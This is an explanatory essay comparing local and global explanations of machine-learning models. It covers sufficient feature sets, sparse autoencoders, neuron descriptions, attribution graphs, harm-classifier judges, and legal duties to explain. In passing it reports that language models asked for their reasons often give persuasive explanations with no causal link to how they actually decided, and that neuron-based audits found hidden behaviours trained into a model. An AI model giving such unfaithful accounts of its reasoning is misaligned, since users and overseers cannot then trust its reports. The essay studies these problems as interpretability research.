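The global sufficient set is easier to find but often less useful. It must include even a feature that changes the decision in only one case out of a billion, so it may contain almost every feature. It also only lists features, and finding the rule that connects them to the decision is a separate problem.

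### Allowing some exceptions

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, relax the definitions so that a set of features only has to preserve the decision with a certain probability. The local version is similar to an anchor. The global version averages this probability over all inputs:

average over x of P(f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where z is a random input and δ is the required probability.

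Suppose all eight kinds of loan applicant are equally common. The average is 0.5 if we know none of the answers, 0.625 if we know one, 0.75 if we know two, and 1 if we know all three, so it rises with each answer. But for a single applicant, an additional answer can lower the probability. As in the SHAP example, the applicant (1,1,0) has a 0.75 probability of approval if we know only her income, but 0.5 if we also know that she has no collateral. With δ = 0.7, {income} is therefore a local reason but {income, collateral} isn't, so removing one feature at a time can miss good explanations.

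Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that the global average never falls when we add a feature. As a result, if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, a fast algorithm can find a minimal global set for any model, including a neural network, while the local task remains NP-hard. A fast algorithm can also find a global set whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, but no fast algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor for local sets unless NP-hard problems can be solved quickly. However, the global calculation uses only the network's outputs on the stored data, so it doesn't show how the network behaves on other inputs.

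These are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to explain. They also have little bearing on gradients or LIME, which don't look for smallest sufficient sets. Computing a gradient takes one backward pass, however hard that search is. Hardness also depends on the type of model. Exact Shapley values, for example, are NP-hard to compute in general, but Lundberg and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for ensembles of trees. We also can't tell from the worst-case results how accurate estimates such as KernelSHAP are.

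## How does the distinction apply to large language models?

Exact global explanations are hard to compute for any neural network, and a large language model is also far too big for a readable copy. Qwen3-32B, an open model, has about 32 billion weights, roughly 500 times as many as AlexNet. The loan network has eight possible inputs, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token texts.

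Local explanations become harder too. A 300-token reply comes from 300 predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it. Gradients, LIME and SHAP can explain any one of these predictions, but a user who asks why the model recommended a drug usually wants a reason for the whole reply. The inputs are also hard to treat separately. The word "bank" means different things in texts about rivers and texts about loans, so its average attribution over many texts is not very informative.

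In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) warn that when users ask a model for its reasons, the explanations it gives often sound persuasive but have no causal connection to the actual reasons.

Global explanations of language models tend to cover either one component or one pattern of behaviour, such as which requests a model treats as harmful.

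### A dictionary of internal features

For each token, a language model keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer adds to. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and then an *MLP block*, often containing thousands of neurons, processes the result. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern of numbers to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation.

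Neurons would be the natural components to describe, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept then corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations, and the directions overlap.

Researchers use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for these directions. It is a second network that they train on the activations x of one layer. Its first half turns x into a much longer list of strengths fᵢ, none of them negative, and its second half rebuilds x by adding up directions dᵢ in those strengths. Training minimises

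|x − Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ,

where the first term penalises a poor copy and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. Each direction is an internal feature, which a person or another language model labels by reading the texts that activate it most.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0) for legal language, (0, 1) for Hebrew and (0.6, 0.8) for DNA sequences. The activations (3, 4) could come from legal language with a strength of 3 and Hebrew with a strength of 4, or from DNA with a strength of 5. Both combinations reproduce the activations exactly, but the strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favours DNA even if the text was a Hebrew contract.

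In one small language model, researchers split a layer of 512 neurons into a dictionary of more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which found the features much easier to interpret.

A dictionary explains a component, or strictly speaking a component of the autoencoder's copy, which can be poor. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. An explanation that follows several layers needs several autoencoders, which may make the predictions even worse. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines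 on AxBench, a test of how well methods detect and control concepts in language models.

### Describing neurons one by one

The second global programme describes the neurons themselves, without an autoencoder. There are too many neurons for people to label, so language models write the descriptions. In OpenAI's 2023 version, GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in the older model GPT-2 and wrote a short description. It then used only the description to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other text. The description's score depends on how well the guesses match the real activations. As in the human tests of activation maximisation on image networks, an explanation is good if it helps someone predict what the neuron will do.

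Most descriptions were bad by this standard. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that they accounted for more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, got much better results with a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They had AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it, and then tested the descriptions in three ways:

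- A second model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- They switched the neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired at best.
- They wrote texts from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

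The first test is easier to pass than it sounds. For a neuron that responds only to Colorado, a description as vague as "western American states" could do nearly as well as "Colorado", because random passages rarely mention either. The second is stricter because the simulation has to be right for each token, but the test covers only strong activations. The third resembles activation maximisation, but it uses the extreme input to test an explanation, whereas activation maximisation treats that input as the explanation.

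A description of what activates a neuron can miss how the neuron affects the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John" both when the answer is the Gospel writer and when it is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron's automated description, which is based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention the name. Shone and Dunlap therefore also look at what each neuron adds to the output.

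### Are neurons "already clean"?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons had been legible all along. A year earlier, Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* had still named sparse autoencoders among the main tools for finding readable concepts in a model. Cammarata thinks researchers can study the neurons directly, because they had misread the evidence that led them to use autoencoders.

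Part of that evidence came from the image classifier Inception V1. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Cammarata now believes the neuron detects a V shape common to both. In another well-known example, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped discover this circuit, says that no later neuron uses the combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second example.

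He also retrained Inception V1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained version were. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, he found that smaller networks had broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. They did not mix more unrelated concepts, as would be expected if superposition were a response to having too few neurons.

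The main evidence for language models is Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron in such a model can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones, so he counts each sign as a separate *pole*. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job (often with small related offshoots), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then developed an offshoot, also responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this *recursive generalization*. The link is clear to someone who watched the neuron develop during training, but someone who sees only the finished neuron might reasonably count two jobs. Knowing how the neuron developed also doesn't tell us what else it responds to. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what one counts as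 "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes.

His 90% and the 1.7% from 2023, which he also mentions, measure different things. The older figure is the share of neurons whose activations a short description could predict fairly well, and the newer one is a judgement about how many jobs a neuron has. A neuron can have one job and still be hard to predict. The figures also come from different models, so they don't show how much of the difference between them is due to better tools.

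Other researchers responded with doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier, *Media Monitor* reports. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture significantly. Cammarata says that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

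Shone and Dunlap's work, in Anthropic's fellowship programme, supports his view of individual neurons. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

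Neuron descriptions already have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model.

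### How many neurons does one token need?

Clean neurons would be easier to use if only a few mattered at a time. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each token, the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%.

Theirs is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. The figure leaves out one expert that is always on. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) calculates that under the same rule the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

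The reply also measures 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rises in the other three families of ordinary models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

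Cammarata's claim about individual neurons could still be right, since 286,000 neurons could each have one clear function. But nobody can read 286,000 labels to understand one token, and even a perfect set of labels would leave out how the neurons combine. The three inputs of the loan network have clear meanings, but we still need the rule "at least two out of three" to know what the network does with them, because a network that required all three would have the same inputs.

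A list of parts also does little to prepare us for new situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one original aim of interpretability research was to predict harmful behaviour before anyone encountered it. Descriptions drawn from a collection of texts show what the neurons do on similar texts, but harmful behaviour may come from inputs that the collection doesn't contain.

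### Attribution graphs

Anthropic researchers introduced *attribution graphs* in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to show how a model's parts combine to produce one output on one prompt. They first train a *transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the MLP blocks compute instead of reconstructing their activations. For a given prompt, they replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features, hold the attention patterns fixed, and add a correction for the transcoder's errors.

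Each internal feature's input is then a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and corrections, so the researchers can calculate every contribution. They draw the active features as nodes and the contributions as arrows, and remove the nodes and arrows that hardly affect the output.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" activates internal features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

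This is a local explanation of a single answer, and it is richer than a saliency map because it includes intermediate steps. But the researchers judged that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also don't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, since the method takes the attention pattern as given.

It would be convenient to read the connections between features from the model's weights once and reuse them for every prompt. Any two internal features have a fixed weight between them, which measures how well the pattern the first adds to the residual stream matches the pattern the second responds to. On a particular prompt, the first feature's direct contribution to the second through the residual stream is this weight times the first feature's activation.

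A global list of weights can mislead because of what the researchers call *interference*. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so almost every pair has some weight between them, including pairs that are never active together. Suppose the weight to "say Austin" is 0.3 from "Texas" and 0.4 from a feature for Hebrew grammar. A list of weights would put the Hebrew feature first, but on the Dallas prompt that feature is inactive and contributes nothing, while "Texas" has an activation of 5 and contributes 1.5. The researchers reduced the problem by emphasizing pairs that are often active together, but the connections then depend on the texts they used to measure this. Local graphs avoid the problem because they include only the features that are active on the prompt.

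### Turning single decisions into rules

Gajcin and colleagues explain a pattern of behaviour instead of a component. They study *language-model judges*, models that assess other text, and in particular two that label requests as harmful or harmless. Because the answer is a single label, the problem of long replies disappears. Their method has a local stage, called CLoVE, and a global stage, called GloVE:

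1. For each request, a separate language model suggests reasons for calling it harmful and reasons for calling it harmless.
2. LIME finds the words that most affected the judge's decision, and a language model discards any reason that these words don't support.
3. The remaining reasons form a local explanation with a "because" part and a "despite" part.
4. GloVE groups similar reasons from many requests. A language model proposes labels for each group, and a fact-checking program selects the label that follows from the most reasons. GloVE merges those reasons and repeats the process until it has a short set of rules.

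One judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. The local explanation attributed this to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". Gajcin and colleagues describe such reasons as sufficient to change the judge's decision, but step 2 only checks that the reasons fit the important words. The judge may have reacted to the words "cut off" without representing anything like distressing imagery.

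They compared the rules with those of GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to locally important words. The table shows the fidelity of both sets of rules to each judge.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
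| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE beat GELPE on six datasets and tied on the seventh. For LlamaGuard, GELPE was ahead on five of the seven, partly because of the measure used. On XSTest, GELPE's F1 score was 0.08 and GloVE's was 0.66. F1 is low when rules miss most of the cases they should find, so GELPE's rules probably classified almost every request as harmless.

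The highest scores, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are also less impressive because almost all the requests in those datasets are harmful. A rule that labels every request harmful would score about as well. GloVE's scores on the mixed datasets, between 0.57 and 0.84, are a better guide.

Gajcin and colleagues also tested the rules and Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod requests surrounded by unrelated text. Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. They count this as robustness, but it is closer to a fault in an explanation, because rules that described Granite Guardian faithfully would have lost accuracy too.

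Eighteen of the researchers' colleagues each studied one of the two sets of rules, then predicted a judge's decisions on ten XSTest requests. They were right 60% of the time with GloVE's rules and 58% with GELPE's, which is not a significant difference. The researchers conclude that people struggled to understand the rules. But GloVE's rules agree with the judges on only 60% to 74% of XSTest requests, so even a participant who applied them perfectly would often have been wrong.

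## Why are local explanations more common in practice?

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2020) reports how roughly fifty people in about thirty organisations used explanations of machine learning models. All the methods they reported deploying were local, although some people had studied global methods in research.

### What organisations and researchers use

About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use explanations. The other thirty or so described what their organisations had done. Attributions were the most common technique, and Shapley values the most common type. The main users were engineers, who checked models before release, followed by experts such as loan officers and content moderators. The people affected by a model's decisions rarely saw an explanation.

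The study is now old, and its design favoured local methods. The researchers concentrated on these because they were already more popular. When they asked what types of explanation people had used, they gave examples based on features, sample cases, counterfactuals and natural language, so someone who had fitted a decision tree to a network might not have thought to mention it.

Local explanations were also the most common kind in more recent counts from medicine. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies in which people, mostly clinicians, tried out explanations from a working AI model. Sixty-nine studies used only local explanations, four used only global ones, and nine used both. SHAP was the most common method, used in 17 studies, followed by Grad-CAM in 7. *A Survey on Human-Centered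 Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) covered 31 evaluations of tools that help clinicians make decisions, more than 80% of which used post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM.

Both reviews count research studies, not hospitals. The type of task partly explains why local explanations were more common. In 50 of the 82 studies, the explanations were meant to support a decision, which usually concerns one patient. Only three studies used explanations to improve a model and only one used them to audit a model, although a global explanation might be more useful for those tasks.

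Download figures show how popular SHAP has become. ClickHouse's *shap* reports 7.5 million downloads of the SHAP package in one month of 2025, while code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* reports about 372,000 for LIME in a month no later than August 2025. By May 2026, SHAP had reached 12.3 million downloads in 30 days, according to pypilb's *shap*. These figures don't show how many people use the packages, because download counts can include automated systems downloading the same package repeatedly, according to PyPI Stats' *Best Alternatives to shap*.

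### Questions about a single case

A customer who is refused a loan usually wants to know about her own application. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine legal experts to judge explanations of a bank's decision to refuse a loan, as if they were advising the bank. Each expert saw a chart of average SHAP values for the whole model and two of three local explanations: SHAP values for the applicant, rules from LORE, and counterfactuals from DiCE, which generates several different ones at once.

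The experts preferred the local explanations. They found the global chart uninformative and wanted to know about the customer's own case. But they generally found the local explanations hard to understand and doubted that a customer could use them to check whether the decision was lawful and fair. Counterfactuals did slightly better in one respect, as a small majority thought they would help a customer contest the decision.

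Nine people is a small sample, and a chart of averages is only one type of global explanation. If the experts had seen a rule as simple as "approve if at least two of the three answers are yes", they might well have preferred it.

The needs of affected people also can't explain most use of local explanations, because these people seldom receive them. One company in the 2020 interviews gave Shapley values to lenders' risk analysts and loan officers but not to borrowers, although customer-support staff could use them. In the healthcare review, only three of the 82 studies examined how people with the relevant health condition responded to the explanations.

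The choice of tools also suggests that affected people are not the main audience, since we would expect counterfactuals to be popular if they were. State and colleagues note that by February 2024, the counterfactual package DiCE had 1.5 million downloads in total, compared with 193 million for SHAP.

Engineers ask about single cases too, because debugging often starts with one wrong output. Bhatt and colleagues describe a company whose networks analysed drivers' faces. Its engineers used heat maps to work out why a network had detected a smile where there was none. They also found that a detector for raised cheeks was focusing on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. This kind of debugging seems to be a better explanation than customer demand for why local explanations were more common in the interviews.

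### What the law asks for

Several laws require reasons for individual decisions. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns someone down to state the specific principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that the decision followed internal policy. Lenders generally list at most four reasons, such as card balances that are too high compared with the credit limits.

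An attribution fits this format well. For the loan applicant (1,0,0), SHAP assigns −1/3 each to her payment record and her lack of collateral, so a lender could list those two.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is less explicit. People subject to a significant and fully automated decision can contest it, and they have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This phrase could equally describe a global or a local explanation. The words "an explanation of the decision reached" appear only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage, so legal scholars have long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation.

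In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case concerned a woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her creditworthiness too low. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score.

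A later court asked an expert what she should receive. The expert's list included:

- the formula behind the score;
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value;
- other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check them for consistency.

The formula and the ranges would be a global explanation of the scoring system, and her own values would be a local explanation of her score.

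According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about her was made that enables her to understand and challenge it. The agency has to explain its procedure and principles but need not disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22*. Closed proceedings can deal with any trade secrets. A credit agency also can't avoid these duties by pointing out that the phone company made the final decision. In a 2023 ruling described in Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the same court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it.

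Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers certain high-risk systems whose decisions significantly harm someone, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that credit scoring is a high-risk use.

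It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns against assuming a blanket extension. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026. However, the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed sections, so a company might argue that Article 86 covers no systems until those rules apply.

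These laws give organisations a reason to produce local explanations but don't prescribe a technique. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods they tested complied with the GDPR. Some laws also call for global explanations. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of the recommender systems that decide what users see.

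### Short answers from ready-made tools

A local explanation can be short even if the network is complicated. One company in the 2020 interviews turned Shapley values into percentages, giving statements like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". For the applicant (1,0,0), the three SHAP values have sizes 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, so she would be told that her payment record and her lack of collateral each made up 40% of the decision, and that her income made up 20% and counted in her favour.

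Popular local tools are easy to run, and they don't look for the shortest exact reason, which can be very hard to compute. The introductory example for the SHAP package uses one line of code to set up the explainer, one to compute the values, and one to draw a chart. The user doesn't have to decide how large a tree may grow, measure its fidelity, or work out what a hidden unit responds to.

Experience with slower local methods suggests that this convenience matters a great deal. *Influence functions* estimate which training examples most affected a prediction. More than half of the organisations in the 2020 interviews favoured them for this purpose, but only one had deployed them. An insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation took too long. The results were also hard to interpret, because the same few unusual drivers tended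 to influence everybody's premium.

### Explanations that look right

Organisations also choose explanations that look right. In the 2020 interviews, they generally treated experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation. One company found LIME less satisfactory than Shapley values because LIME's explanations didn't match human intuition. Of the eight deployments that Bhatt and colleagues list, organisations evaluated explanations for faithfulness in only one, the smile detector, and in three they evaluated completeness, which checks only that the contributions add up.

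An organisation that selects explanation methods by how well their results agree with experts will tend to reject methods that reveal a network's mistakes. It is more useful to treat a surprising explanation as a reason to investigate the model, as many of the engineers in the study did.

Gambetti and colleagues found that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust in a tool and their confidence in their diagnoses. The explanations also often increased mental effort and failed to match how clinicians reason. Most of the studies behind these findings had fewer than 25 clinicians. Even if the effect on trust is real, it is an improvement only when the model warrants more trust, because a tool that makes every prediction look more convincing also makes wrong predictions look more convincing.

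### Who needs a global explanation

Several of the data scientists who did not yet use explanations had questions about a model as a whole. One had 60 features and wondered whether five would work as well. Others wanted to find the kinds of input on which a model performed badly. One organisation could measure how far each feature had drifted since training, but wanted to know which drifting features mattered most to the model.

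The financial firms in the study had to review every model internally before using it. US guidance, SR 11-7, asked them to check that each model was conceptually sound, monitor it, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Explanations of individual decisions provide little evidence for such a review. If a fault affects one applicant in 1,000, a reviewer who reads the explanations for 200 randomly chosen applicants has only an 18% chance of seeing an affected case. Explanations of past decisions also can't show how the network will treat new kinds of applicants, such as those who apply during a recession.

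Systematic bias can be invisible even if every individual explanation is true. Suppose the loan network approves most people who have two of three things, a steady income, a clean record and collateral, but requires all three from anyone who lives in a certain district. The bank tells a rejected applicant from that district, who has a steady income and a clean record, that she would have got the loan with collateral. It tells her neighbour, who has an income and collateral, that he needed a clean record. Both explanations are correct, but neither mentions the district, because the bank has reasonably set its software not to suggest moving house.

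SHAP would at least give the district a negative value in both cases. But the two applicants would not know whether people with the same answers were getting loans in other districts, or how many others the rule affected. One of the legal experts found it hard to imagine how an individual could assess the risk of discrimination from the explanations in the study. A regulator or journalist would need to compare groups of applicants or find the rule itself.

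A readable global explanation can help experts audit a model. In the healthcare review's only auditing study, health experts went through a model designed to be understood and could remove any risk functions they considered problematic. Researchers who use a model to learn about a disease also need more than explanations of individual cases, because an attribution for one patient doesn't show whether a factor matters in general. Nine of the 82 studies had this kind of aim, such as understanding the risk factors for coronary heart disease. However, even a global explanation describes the disease correctly only if the model does.

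For images, people who want a global explanation may have no practical way to get one. The company that analysed drivers' faces could inspect the heat maps for one video, but it had 100 million frames. Averaging the maps made no sense, because the same pixel shows different things in different frames. The company considered grouping similar maps, much as SpRAy does, but people would still have had to label the groups.

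### How SHAP summary plots blur the contrast

For tabular data, SHAP has made one kind of global explanation almost as easy to produce as a local one. In 2020, the company that supplied Shapley values to lenders was planning to give risk analysts an overview by averaging the values over everyone with the same outcome, such as all refused applicants. The SHAP package now includes similar summaries. Four of the six charts in its introductory example for tabular data combine many predictions, and the other two each explain a single prediction.

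Much of the use of SHAP may therefore be global, at least in the sense of a summary statistic. Download counts can't distinguish the two uses, nor can a survey that records only whether somebody used SHAP. The healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues is better evidence because it recorded the scope of the explanations separately from the method. Only 13 of the 82 studies included a global explanation of any kind.

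Like other summary statistics, these charts don't fully specify the model's rule. A network that made the opposite decisions to the loan network, refusing everyone with two or more yeses, would have the same bar chart. A summary plot would distinguish the two because its colours show whether a "yes" raises or lowers the output. But with thirty inputs, a reader could rarely work out the rule from the plot alone.
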